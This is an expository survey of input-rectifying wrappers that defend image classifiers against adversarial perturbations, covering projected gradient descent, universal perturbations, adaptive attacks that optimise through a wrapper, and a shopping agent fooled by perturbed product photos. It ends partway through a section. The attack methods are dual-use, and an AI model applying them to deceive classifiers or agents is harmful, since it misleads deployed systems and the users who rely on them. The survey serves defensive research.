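# Input-rectifying wrappers against adversarial attacks, and the attacks that target the wrapper

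## Adversarial perturbations and what the attacker knows

An input-rectifying wrapper sits in front of a trained classifier and tries to remove adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that an attacker makes to an input so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The wrapper alters an incoming image before passing it on and leaves the classifier unchanged, which is useful when the classifier is hard to retrain. However, an attacker who knows about the wrapper can attack it and the classifier as a single system. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, called such attacks "counter-counter attacks" and advised keeping the wrapper secret to prevent them.

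### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of brightness values, 150,528 of them for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours. A neural network turns these numbers into a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Its loss, $L(x, y)$, measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to $y$. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

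Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase it. To choose the changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if one brightness value increased slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass.

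*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an input can matter. The model's output is the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so adding a perturbation $\rho$ changes the output by $w \cdot \rho$. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker changes the output most by moving every value by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. The output then shifts by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values. With 150,528 values, an average weight of 0.001 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.03, the shift is about 4.5, even though each value moves by at most 3% of its range. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but the paper argues that they are close enough to linear for the explanation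 to hold, and takes the success of a one-step attack built on that assumption as evidence.

### The budget

An attacker with no limit could replace the image with a different one, so any claim of robustness needs a budget, the largest perturbation allowed. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways:

$$\|\rho\|_\infty = \max_i |\rho_i| \qquad\qquad \|\rho\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

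The maximum norm limits the change to each value separately. Digital images commonly store brightness in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 levels. A value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the range in either direction, and the attacker may change every value in the image this way. Papers that keep the 0–255 scale write the same budget as 8.

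The second measure, the Euclidean norm, limits the total size of the perturbation but lets the attacker choose how to spread it across the image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used a Euclidean limit of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is enough to change every colour value by about 5 levels, or to move about 60 of them from one end of the scale to the other.

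Neither norm describes a limit that a real attacker would respect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, conceded this but defended the norms because they make claims precise enough to refute, and because a system that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Larger budgets can also be realistic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested perturbations of up to 64/255, a quarter of the pixel range, on product photos in a simulated web shop. The changes were visible, but two annotators classified the perturbed photos at least as accurately as clean ones.

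### Projected gradient descent

The attack that recurs throughout this field is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed it as the yardstick for every attack that relies on gradients. One round of it is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the budget. In full, the attacker proceeds as follows.

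1. Start from a random point within the budget around the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every brightness value by $\alpha$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed value.
5. Go back to step 2 until the planned number of rounds is over.

Suppose a value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. If the random start moves the value to 123 and the gradient stays positive, the next steps take it to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection cuts 129 back to 128. The value then stays at 128 unless the gradient changes sign. The attacker is climbing the loss, so the "descent" in the name refers to the negative of the loss. For a Euclidean budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, a step that Akhtar and Mian (2018) also describe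 in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. The projection then shrinks the whole perturbation to the allowed length.

Many small steps do more damage than one large one, since the gradient changes along the way. Mądry and his co-authors attacked a network they had hardened by training it on perturbed images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. With a budget of 8, the network's accuracy was 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not exclude rare perturbations that are far more damaging.

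### Universal perturbations

Projected gradient descent, as described, starts afresh for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed $\rho$ that works on most of them. For a classifier $C$ and images $x$ from a distribution $D$, the definition that Akhtar and colleagues use is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big(C(x+\rho) \neq C(x)\big) \geq \delta \quad\text{with}\quad \|\rho\|_p \leq \xi .$$

The perturbation changes the label with probability at least $\delta$, the fooling ratio, and its norm is at most the budget $\xi$. (Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced the idea, write the probability bound as $1-\delta$, so their $\delta$ is the share of images whose labels may stay the same.) A change from one wrong label to another counts as fooling, because the definition compares the new label with the old one rather than with the true label.

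To find such a perturbation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors went through a set of images one by one. If the current perturbation did not already change an image's label, they computed the smallest addition that would carry the image across the classifier's decision boundary, added it to the perturbation, and projected the result back into the budget. They repeated the passes until the fooling ratio over the set reached the target. With 10,000 images and a maximum-norm budget of 10, the perturbations changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of images outside the set, across the six networks they attacked. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, fooled one network on more than 30% of new images.

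An attacker computes a universal perturbation in advance and then only has to add it to each image, without computing a gradient or querying the classifier. Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) also stress this advantage in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. An attacker who has a weak device, or who sees each image only for an instant, can therefore still use the perturbation. It may work even if it was computed on a different network from the one under attack. A perturbation computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of five other networks.

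### Access and awareness

It is easy to confuse what an attacker can get from the system with whether the attacker designed the attack with the defence in mind. The attacker may be able to get the system's weights, the scores it gives each label, only the final label, or nothing. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind, while an unaware attacker knows the classifier but not the wrapper. The current taxonomy of NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise lists an attacker's capabilities, such as sending queries, separately from the attacker's knowledge.

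The common labels can obscure whether an attacker knows about the wrapper as well as the classifier. "White-box" means full knowledge, which Carlini and colleagues take to include the defence. Lin and colleagues use "grey-box" for an attacker who has every weight of the classifier but does not know about the wrapper. In their web shop, a shopping agent reads a page with five products and picks one. Anyone can download the model behind the agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, so a seller can compute a perturbation on it and upload the altered photo without knowing what cleaning step the operator has added. With a diffusion-based purifier, which adds noise to the image and then removes it, the agent still chose correctly on 85.0% of attacked pages. With simple filters that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, it chose correctly on at most 40.0%.

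An attacker who knows about the defence can succeed more often. Lin and his co-authors cite PRAC, an earlier attack on the Qwen3-VL model, in which JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%. When the attackers optimised through the compression, the rate rose to 53.3%. An attacker can also prepare for a defence by guessing what it might be. In Lin's own tests on photographs containing text, perturbations that could survive mild JPEG compression did poorly against strong compression. Adding a perturbation prepared for a wider range of compression strengths lowered accuracy behind a strong JPEG filter from 70.6% to 58.5%, even though the attacker had not seen the filter.

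An attacker who sees only the network's scores can search by trial and error. Akhtar and Mian describe an attack that changes one pixel. It keeps 400 candidates, each a position and a colour, alters them at random, and retains those that shift the network's probabilities most. It fooled three networks on 70.97% of the tested images without using gradients. If a wrapper stands in front of the classifier, the scores already include the wrapper's effect, so the search adjusts to the wrapper even if the attacker does not know about it. Labels alone can be enough for an adaptive attacker. Some defences cause gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial inputs. Carlini and his co-authors point out that an attacker who suspects this can recover useful gradients by sending inputs and recording the labels.

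Attackers with no access to the target must craft the perturbation on a surrogate, a system of their own, and hope that it carries over to the target, as the VGG-19 perturbation did. How well it carries over depends on what they know. Mądry and colleagues measured this on their hardened CIFAR-10 network with the seven-step attack.

| System on which the attacker computed the perturbation | Accuracy of the hardened network |
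|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.3% |
| A copy trained without the defence | 86.0% |
| An independent copy trained with the defence | 64.2% |
| The hardened network itself | 50.0% |

An attacker who ignored the defence achieved almost nothing. The defender lost nearly 22 more points when the attacker knew the training recipe but none of the target's weights, and another 14 when the attacker also had the weights. This defence was a training method, not a wrapper, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to wrappers, but each kind of knowledge clearly gave the attacker a separate advantage.

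Carlini and his co-authors see no justification for testing a defense only against attackers who are unaware of it. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a design should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

### Attack, counter, counter-counter attack

The attacker first finds a perturbation $\rho$ that makes the bare classifier $C$ mislabel $x + \rho$. The defender then adds a rectifier $R$, a function that alters the input so that $C(R(x+\rho))$ is again the label of the clean image, and may also add a detector that decides whether an input needs rectifying. The attacker then looks for a new perturbation $\rho'$, within the same budget, that makes the wrapped system's output $C(R(x+\rho'))$ wrong. If $R$ is itself a neural network, like the perturbation rectifying network of Akhtar and colleagues, projected gradient descent still applies, because the attacker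 can backpropagate through the classifier and then the rectifier to the input.

The attacker therefore faces the same kind of problem in the third step as in the first, but with a longer function. The defender's position is worse than it looks in the second step, because a rectifier that undoes every perturbation on hand may still fail on those an attacker computes afterwards. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw a limited version of this problem without a wrapper when they retrained a network on images carrying ten universal perturbations, then computed a new one for the retrained network. The fooling ratio fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, so the new perturbation still fooled the network on about three images in four.

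### Clean cost, attack success and robust accuracy

A wrapper that turned every input into the same grey square would make the classifier immune to perturbation but useless. So the first measure of a defence is its loss of clean accuracy, which is the accuracy on unperturbed inputs without the wrapper minus the accuracy with it. This loss can depend on details that aren't central to the defence, such as image resolution. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a diffusion purifier lowered clean accuracy on questions about photographs containing text by 4.0 percentage points when it ran at the photographs' own resolution, and by 35.7 points when it first shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels, as its designers' version does.

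Attack success is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and that goal varies. A universal perturbation succeeds if it changes the label to any other label. In the web shop, an attack succeeded only if the agent picked the attacker's product. If the agent picked some third product, the attack counted as a failure, even though the shopper was no better served. Attack success and accuracy under attack therefore need not add up to 100%.

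Robust accuracy, in its strict sense, is the share of inputs that the system labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\rho\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{C(R(x+\rho)) = y\}\Big].$$

The expression in braces is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single successful perturbation makes the input count as misclassified. Nobody can try every perturbation on a network of realistic size, so a test runs one attack, or takes the worst result from several, and counts the inputs that are still classified correctly. If 600 out of 1,000 are, the robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack may lower that bound.

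## The perturbation rectifying network

Akhtar and colleagues built a wrapper with two parts. The perturbation rectifying network alters the incoming image, and a detector decides whether the classifier should label the altered image or the original. They designed both parts for universal perturbations and presented the system as the first dedicated defence against them.

### The rectifier

The rectifier is a small convolutional network that takes a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and returns another of the same size. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and produces one grid of numbers, called a feature map, for each filter. The first layer uses 3 by 3 filters to turn the three colour channels into 64 feature maps. Five residual blocks follow, each with two convolutional layers. A residual block adds its input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to learn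 a correction. Two final layers reduce the 64 maps to 16 and then to three colour channels. If the blocks also use 3 by 3 filters, the whole network has about 380,000 weights, and each output value depends only on a window of 27 by 27 input pixels.

To train the rectifier, the authors attached it to the front of the classifier and kept the classifier's weights frozen. In the notation of the previous section, they minimised

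$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(C(R_\theta(x_i')),\, C(x_i)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the rectifier's weights, $x_i$ is a clean image, $x_i'$ is the same image with or without a perturbation, and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. For each training image the procedure is as follows.

1. The classifier labels the clean image.
2. With probability one half, a universal perturbation is added to the image.
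3. The rectifier alters the image, and the classifier scores the result.
4. The loss compares these scores with the label from step 1. Backpropagation carries the gradient through the frozen classifier to the rectifier, and only the rectifier's weights change.

The target in step 4 is the label the classifier predicts, not the true label. Training therefore needs no human labels, but the rectifier also learns to preserve the classifier's mistakes.

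Chaubey and colleagues say the network is meant to restore the original image, but its training only rewards outputs that the classifier labels correctly. The loss never compares the rectified image with the clean one, so the two can differ in any way that doesn't affect the classifier's prediction. The training set also includes clean images, because without them the rectifier could learn to treat every input as perturbed.

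### Synthetic perturbations

A rectifier trained on more perturbations should handle new ones better, but real universal perturbations are slow to compute. Akhtar, Liu and Mian report in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations (Supplementary material)* that computing one for GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, takes several hours. For each classifier, they used the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to compute 25 perturbations with a maximum norm of 10 and 25 with a Euclidean norm of 2,000. Each had to have a fooling ratio of at least 80%, and no two of the same type could have a dot product above 0.15, which prevented near-copies. They used 20 of each type for training and five for testing.

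The authors then extended each training set from 20 to 250 with synthetic perturbations. Their Algorithm 1 does this for the maximum norm by a random walk:

1. Compute the average Euclidean length of the real perturbations, and scale a copy of each one to length 1.
2. Start a new perturbation at zero.
3. Pick one of the scaled copies at random, multiply it by a random number between 0 and the budget, and add it to the new perturbation.
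4. Repeat step 3 until the largest entry reaches the budget.
5. Keep the result if its Euclidean length is at least the average from step 1, and discard it otherwise.
6. Return to step 2 until there are enough new perturbations.

Step 5 is necessary because a perturbation can reach the limit at one brightness value while hardly changing the rest of the image. The Euclidean-norm version needs no such check because its walk ends when the perturbation reaches the required length. Each step of that walk covers a random fraction of the remaining length. Generating 230 perturbations took about one minute for the Euclidean norm and nearly ten minutes for the maximum norm.

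The walk only moves forwards along the real perturbations, so every synthetic one is a sum of real ones with positive weights. The authors justified this with theoretical work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors, which found that the decision boundaries around different images curve sharply along shared directions. A small push along such a direction can change the labels of many images, and the real perturbations show where those directions are. The synthetic perturbations generally fooled the classifiers less often than the real ones, but training consistently converged earlier and produced a better rectifier when they were added.

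They could not add new directions, however. Sums of 20 perturbations all lie within a space of at most 20 dimensions, whereas an image has 150,528. The printed examples are also close to their sources. The dot product with the nearest real perturbation is 0.71 for the Euclidean example and 0.83 for the maximum-norm one. The rectifier was therefore trained on 250 variations of 20 patterns, all from one algorithm.

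### The detector and the decision rule

The detector uses the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of cosine patterns of different frequencies. Each pattern has a coefficient that measures how strongly it is present. Discarding the small coefficients compresses the image and may also remove a perturbation. When this compression was tested as a defence on its own, GoogLeNet's accuracy on 10,000 images with Euclidean perturbations was at best 47.91%, compared with 65.97% after the rectifier and 69.30% on the clean images. The right amount of compression also depends on whether the image is perturbed, which the defender does not know.

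They therefore used the transform to detect perturbations instead of removing them. The detector takes the difference between the rectifier's input and its output, $x - R(x)$, and converts it to greyscale. It then computes the transform and takes the logarithm of the absolute value of each coefficient. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, uses these values to decide whether the input was clean or perturbed. The difference is attractive to work with because most of the picture cancels out, leaving any perturbation that the rectifier removed.

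If $D(x)$ is 1 when the detector finds a perturbation and 0 when it does not, the wrapped system returns

$$\hat{y}(x) = \begin{cases} C(R(x)) & \text{if } D(x) = 1,\\ C(x) & \text{if } D(x) = 0. \end{cases}$$

The rectifier runs on every image, because the detector needs its output, but the classifier labels the rectified version only if the detector fires. Missing a perturbed image is much worse than a false alarm, because the classifier then labels that image without any protection. After a false alarm, the classifier labels the rectified version of a clean image, which the authors found sometimes lowered accuracy by 1–2%.

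### Tests and results

The authors used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took five crops from each of 40,000 images to get 200,000 training images, and added perturbations to about half of these. They trained a separate wrapper for each norm and each of three classifiers: CaffeNet, VGG-F and GoogLeNet. They chose these classifiers because computing enough perturbations for them was feasible.

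For testing they used 10,000 images that the wrapper had not seen, and the five perturbations of each type that they had held back. Each image had an even chance of receiving one. Protocol A used all 10,000 images, while Protocol B used only those that the classifier labelled correctly when clean. Four metrics summarise the results, where accuracy is always that of the classifier on the images in question:

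- PRN-gain is the rise in accuracy on perturbed images due to the rectifier, divided by the accuracy after rectification.
- PRN-restoration is the accuracy on the half-clean, half-perturbed test set after the rectifier has altered every image, divided by the accuracy on clean images.
- Detection rate is the share of images that the detector correctly classifies as clean or perturbed.
- Defence rate is the accuracy of the full system on the mixed test set, divided by the accuracy on clean images.

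When the training and test perturbations were of the same type, the results were as follows, all in percent.

| Classifier and norm | PRN-gain (A) | PRN-restoration (A) | Detection rate (A) | Defence rate (A) | Defence rate (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, Euclidean | 77.0 | 97.0 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 94.8 |
| GoogLeNet, maximum | 73.9 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 93.7 |
| CaffeNet, Euclidean | 67.2 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 93.6 |
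| CaffeNet, maximum | 78.4 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| VGG-F, Euclidean | 72.1 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 95.5 | 91.4 |
| VGG-F, maximum | 84.1 | 90.3 | 98.6 | 92.2 | 87.9 |

The rectifier accounts for most of the defense's performance. For GoogLeNet with Euclidean perturbations, adding the detector raised the score only from 97.0% to 97.4% under Protocol A.

Defence rates are lower under Protocol B because every image starts with a correct label, so any change of label is an error. Under Protocol A, about three in ten of GoogLeNet's labels are already wrong, and changing one of those adds no error. Protocol B is therefore the better guide to how often an attack still succeeds. GoogLeNet's 94.8% means about 5% of the images ended up with a wrong label. If nearly all of these errors fell on the perturbed half, roughly one perturbed image in ten still fooled the system.

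The best result was a defence rate of 97.5%, which GoogLeNet's wrapper achieved against Euclidean perturbations after training on maximum-norm ones. Akhtar and colleagues report this as "up to 97.5%" in the preprint's abstract, but give 96.4% in the abstract of the published conference version.

In the opposite direction, the detection rate for GoogLeNet fell to 81.3%, which the authors linked to its smaller perturbations. With a maximum norm of 10, these had an average Euclidean length of about 2,400, compared with 2,850 for the other two classifiers. The defence rate was still 94.3%, so most of the detector's errors must have been harmless, either false alarms or misses on images that the classifier labelled correctly anyway.

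The authors also tested whether a wrapper trained for one classifier could protect another. These are the defence rates for the maximum norm under Protocol A.

| Wrapper trained for | Protecting GoogLeNet | Protecting CaffeNet | Protecting VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 96.4 | 73.8 | 74.8 |
| CaffeNet | 85.4 | 95.2 | 88.9 |
| VGG-F | 88.4 | 93.5 | 92.2 |

CaffeNet and VGG-F have similar architectures, and each network's wrapper worked nearly as well on the other. GoogLeNet's wrapper did much worse on either. The authors conjectured that this pattern comes from the perturbations, since a universal perturbation computed on one network often fools another.

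### The score of an undefended network

A defence rate of 97.4% is on a scale that effectively starts at 50%. Half the test images are clean, and a classifier with no wrapper labels those with its usual accuracy, so it would score 50% even if the perturbations reduced its accuracy on the other half to zero.

The actual starting point for GoogLeNet with Euclidean perturbations follows from figures that the authors published, though this is arithmetic and not a measurement of theirs. The rectifier brought accuracy on perturbed images to 65.97%. A PRN-gain of 77.0% means that 77% of this accuracy was due to the rectifier, so the undefended accuracy was

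$$0.23 \times 65.97\% \approx 15.2\%.$$

With clean accuracy at 69.30%, the undefended network's accuracy on the mixed test set would be

$$\frac{69.30\% + 15.2\%}{2} \approx 42.2\%.$$

Dividing by 69.30% gives about 61%. The score was therefore already about 61% without the wrapper, which raised it to 97.4%. This is still a large effect, recovering about 93% of the accuracy lost to the perturbations. On perturbed images alone, accuracy rose by about 51 percentage points. The "gain" of 77% is larger only because the metric divides this rise by the accuracy after rectification.

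Given a restoration of 97.0% on the mixed set and an accuracy of 65.97% on perturbed images, accuracy on clean images that pass through the rectifier should be about 68.5%, which is less than one percentage point below the accuracy without it.

Borkar, Heide and Karam (2019), in *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration*, measured the undefended score directly, using their own perturbations. GoogLeNet scored 68.2% for the Euclidean norm and 69.1% for the maximum norm. Their perturbations were evidently weaker, since GoogLeNet's accuracy was 26.0% under those with a maximum norm of 10. Across five networks and both norms, undefended scores ranged from 59.6% to 70.9%.

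These baselines matter most for the weaker results. CaffeNet scored 59.6% without protection in Borkar's test for the maximum norm. If the original experiment had a similar baseline, GoogLeNet's wrapper recovered only about a third of CaffeNet's loss by raising its score to 73.8%.

### Larger budgets and other algorithms

The original experiments tested the wrapper only on perturbations from the same algorithm, and with the same two budgets, as those used in training. Borkar and colleagues went beyond both limits when they compared the wrapper with their own defence, which repairs feature maps inside the classifier. They first raised the budget. Both defences had been trained only on perturbations with a maximum norm of 10. The scores below are for CaffeNet on the same half-clean scale, in percent.

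| Budget | No defence | Rectifier and detector | Feature repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.6 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| 15 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| 20 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 89.6 |
| 25 | 51.9 | 52.6 | 85.4 |

The wrapper lost most of its benefit when the perturbation budget rose from 10 to 15, and almost all of it at 25. Borkar's team noted that perturbations of 25 are visible. Their own defence declined much more slowly, so training at a budget of 10 does not make such a steep decline inevitable.

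Borkar and his colleagues also tested the rectifier against universal perturbations made by other methods, again with a maximum norm of 10. It raised CaffeNet's score from 64.5% to 72.9% against one of them, Fast Feature Fool. Against NAG, which trains a neural network to generate perturbations, the score fell from 67.0% to 66.0%. The rectifier's small loss of accuracy on clean images could explain that drop. Against a third method, which derives perturbations from the singular vectors of a layer's gradients, the score fell from 81.5% to 73.2%. This drop is too large to be explained by the loss on clean images, so the rectifier must have made some perturbed images harder to classify.

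An earlier test had already found this weakness. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, introduced an attack that never considers labels or decision boundaries. It looks for a perturbation that makes the network's convolutional layers respond as strongly as possible, by minimising

$$-\log \prod_{i=1}^{K} \|l_i(\delta)\|_2 \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty < \xi,$$

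where $\delta$ is the perturbation, $l_i(\delta)$ is the output of layer $i$ and $K$ is the number of layers. Strong spurious responses in the early layers disturb the later ones, and the label often changes as a result. The simplest version feeds the network nothing but the perturbation. A second version adds it to random noise with roughly the brightness range of real images, and a third adds it to images from the training set.

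Mopuri and his co-authors computed these perturbations on plain GoogLeNet, with a budget of 10, and tested them on GoogLeNet behind the rectifying network, using code from its authors. They also tested ten simple image transformations as alternative defences. The table gives clean accuracy and fooling rates, in percent, for some of these defences.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Moosavi-Dezfooli's algorithm | New attack, no data | New attack, noise | New attack, training images |
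|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.74 | 78.5 | 58.62 | 71.44 | 83.54 |
| Rectifying network | 68.90 | 21.35 | 31.34 | 46.60 | 52.50 |
| JPEG (75%) | 67.50 | 42.62 | 35.66 | 51.22 | 61.38 |
| JPEG (50%) | 64.16 | 31.40 | 29.34 | 41.84 | 44.62 |
| Bilateral filter | 60.28 | 22.74 | 17.06 | 21.50 | 22.34 |
| Gaussian blur | 58.12 | 32.78 | 25.80 | 35.62 | 32.66 |

The rectifying network had the lowest fooling rate of any defence tested against the algorithm it was trained on. Against the strongest version of the new attack, however, its fooling rate was 52.50%, more than twice that of the bilateral filter, which is not trained on perturbations. The bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, which blurs an image while keeping its edges.

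Mopuri and colleagues concluded that the network provides "scarce security" against methods it has not trained on. This is somewhat harsh, because the rectifier still prevented more than a third of the label changes that the strongest version would otherwise have caused. Six of the ten transformations did better against that version, but each lowered clean accuracy by at least 5.5 points, and the bilateral filter lowered it by more than nine, while the rectifying network lowered it by less than one. The mildest compression lowered clean accuracy by about two points and did worse than the rectifying network against every attack in the table. Mopuri's results show that the rectifier generalises poorly, but not that a simple filter is the better choice for an operator who also cares about clean images.

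The rectifier failed because its training set covered too narrow a range of perturbations. Mopuri and his co-authors aimed their perturbations at the bare classifier and did not adapt them to the rectifier, so keeping the rectifier secret would have made no difference. A defender could reasonably respond by training on perturbations from more algorithms. Adaptive attacks are a separate problem. Borkar's team found that a universal attack with access to the rectifier's gradients reached a fooling ratio of 87% on CaffeNet.

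Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained classifiers to resist universal perturbations without computing any for training. They observed that a universal perturbation concentrates the activity of a network's deep layers in a few neurons, and they fine-tuned classifiers on images altered to produce the same concentration. They tested targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Across seven networks, the average success rate of these attacks fell from 79.4% to 2.8%, and accuracy on attacked images rose from 12.6% to 69.3%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two points.

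The method also generalised much better than the rectifying network had. Four other attack algorithms, tested on six of the networks, had average success rates below 3%. However, the perturbations were generated using the networks before fine-tuning, so these figures apply to an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The method also changes the classifier's weights, which a wrapper is meant to avoid.

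Sun and colleagues compared their method with DensePure, a more recent kind of wrapper than the rectifying network, which they did not test. DensePure repeatedly denoises an image with different random seeds and takes a majority vote over the resulting labels. It needs no examples of universal perturbations either, and it does not change the classifier. With DensePure, accuracy under attack was 80.2%, higher than with Sun and colleagues' method, but accuracy on clean images fell by 12.1 points.

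## What a rectifier does to an input, from filters to diffusion models

Akhtar and colleagues trained their rectifying network only to preserve the classifier's label. Other rectifiers aim at the image itself, so "removing a perturbation" can mean any of three things:

- Restoring the image: $R(x+\rho)$ is close to the clean image $x$.
- Making the image typical: $R(x+\rho)$ resembles natural images in general, whether or not it is close to $x$.
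- Restoring the label: $C(R(x+\rho)) = C(x)$, whatever the image looks like.

Perfect restoration would achieve all three, but an imperfect rectifier can achieve one without the others. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures from image compression that help separate them. Distortion is the average distance between an original and its reconstruction. Realism is $-d(p_{\hat X}, p_X)$, where $d$ measures how far the distribution of reconstructions is from that of natural images. A rectifier that replaced every input with a random photograph would have perfect realism, but the resulting labels would be useless.

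Closeness to the clean image does not guarantee the right label either. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) put several denoising networks in front of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier. Their attacks on the classifier had a budget of 16/255 and did not account for the denoisers.

| Denoiser | Distance from the clean image | Accuracy under attack |
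|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Bottleneck network, trained on pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-shaped network, trained on pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| U-shaped network, trained on label scores | larger than with no denoiser | 69.2% |

The U-shaped network trained on pixels brought the images closest to their originals, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no denoiser. The most successful denoiser left the images further from their originals than the attack had.

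### Fixed transformations

The simplest rectifiers apply one rule to every image and need no training. Many use quantisation, which replaces each number with the nearest entry in a coarser list. Reducing the bit depth quantises brightness directly. With three bits instead of eight, only 8 of the 256 levels remain, about 36 apart. Every value from 92 to 108 becomes 109, so a perturbation within a budget of 8 doesn't change the result for a value of 100.

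A value of 95, however, lies near the boundary at 91. The attacker can lower it to 87, which rounds to 73 instead of 109, so quantisation turns a change of 8 levels into one of 36. About 44% of the 256 possible values lie within 8 of a boundary. Quantisation therefore erases a perturbation in some places and amplifies it in others, and an attacker who knows the boundaries can target values near them.

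JPEG compression quantises frequencies instead of brightness values. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applies the discrete cosine transform to each, divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The steps are larger for high frequencies, which people barely notice, so many of those coefficients become zero. A perturbation that alternates rapidly between pixels mostly disappears, while one that varies slowly across the block can survive. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation and the image, and adds visible artefacts that were absent from the classifier's training data.

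Blurring averages neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation's signs vary independently from pixel to pixel, averaging over 5 by 5 pixels reduces it to about a fifth of its size. If the signs agree across a larger patch, the perturbation passes through the middle of that patch at full strength. Blurring also removes real texture, because the filter averages texture and perturbations in the same way.

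Neural networks trained for compression can avoid some of these artefacts. An encoder reduces the image to a short code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that code. A decoder trained for realism fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the code has lost the original. Räber and his co-authors tested networks whose realism they could adjust. The attacker knew the compressor and had a budget of 4/255. With one such network, ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, was 16.3% accurate at low realism and 34.5% accurate at high realism, compared with 5.2% with JPEG. The researchers suggest that the added detail obscures the perturbation and keeps the image within the range of pictures that the classifier can handle.

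### Trained denoisers

A trained denoiser learns from pairs of clean and attacked images. Liao et al. first trained two networks to minimise $\|x - \hat x\|$, the total absolute difference between the clean image and the denoised one. One was a bottleneck network, which compresses the image into low-resolution feature maps and rebuilds it from them. This lost so much detail that accuracy on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. The other was a U-shaped network, which has extra connections between layers of the same resolution. It predicts only the perturbation and subtracts it from the input, which kept clean accuracy at 75.3%.

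To find out why the closer images did worse, Liao's team measured how far the denoised image disturbed each layer $l$ of the classifier:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|},$$

where $f_l$ is the layer's response. On 30 attacked images, the disturbance after pixel denoising started small but grew from layer to layer, until it was nearly as large as the disturbance from the original attack. Gaussian noise did not grow in this way. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues suggests a reason: a denoiser that removes only part of a perturbation leaves a weaker copy of a pattern that still matches the network's weights.

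The authors therefore changed the loss to

$$\|f_l(\hat x) - f_l(x)\|,$$

which compares the classifier's responses to the two images instead of their pixels. The classifier itself stays frozen. They tried this with the last convolutional layer and with the label scores, and also trained a denoiser to make the classifier return the true label. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column uses attacks computed on a network that played no part in training.

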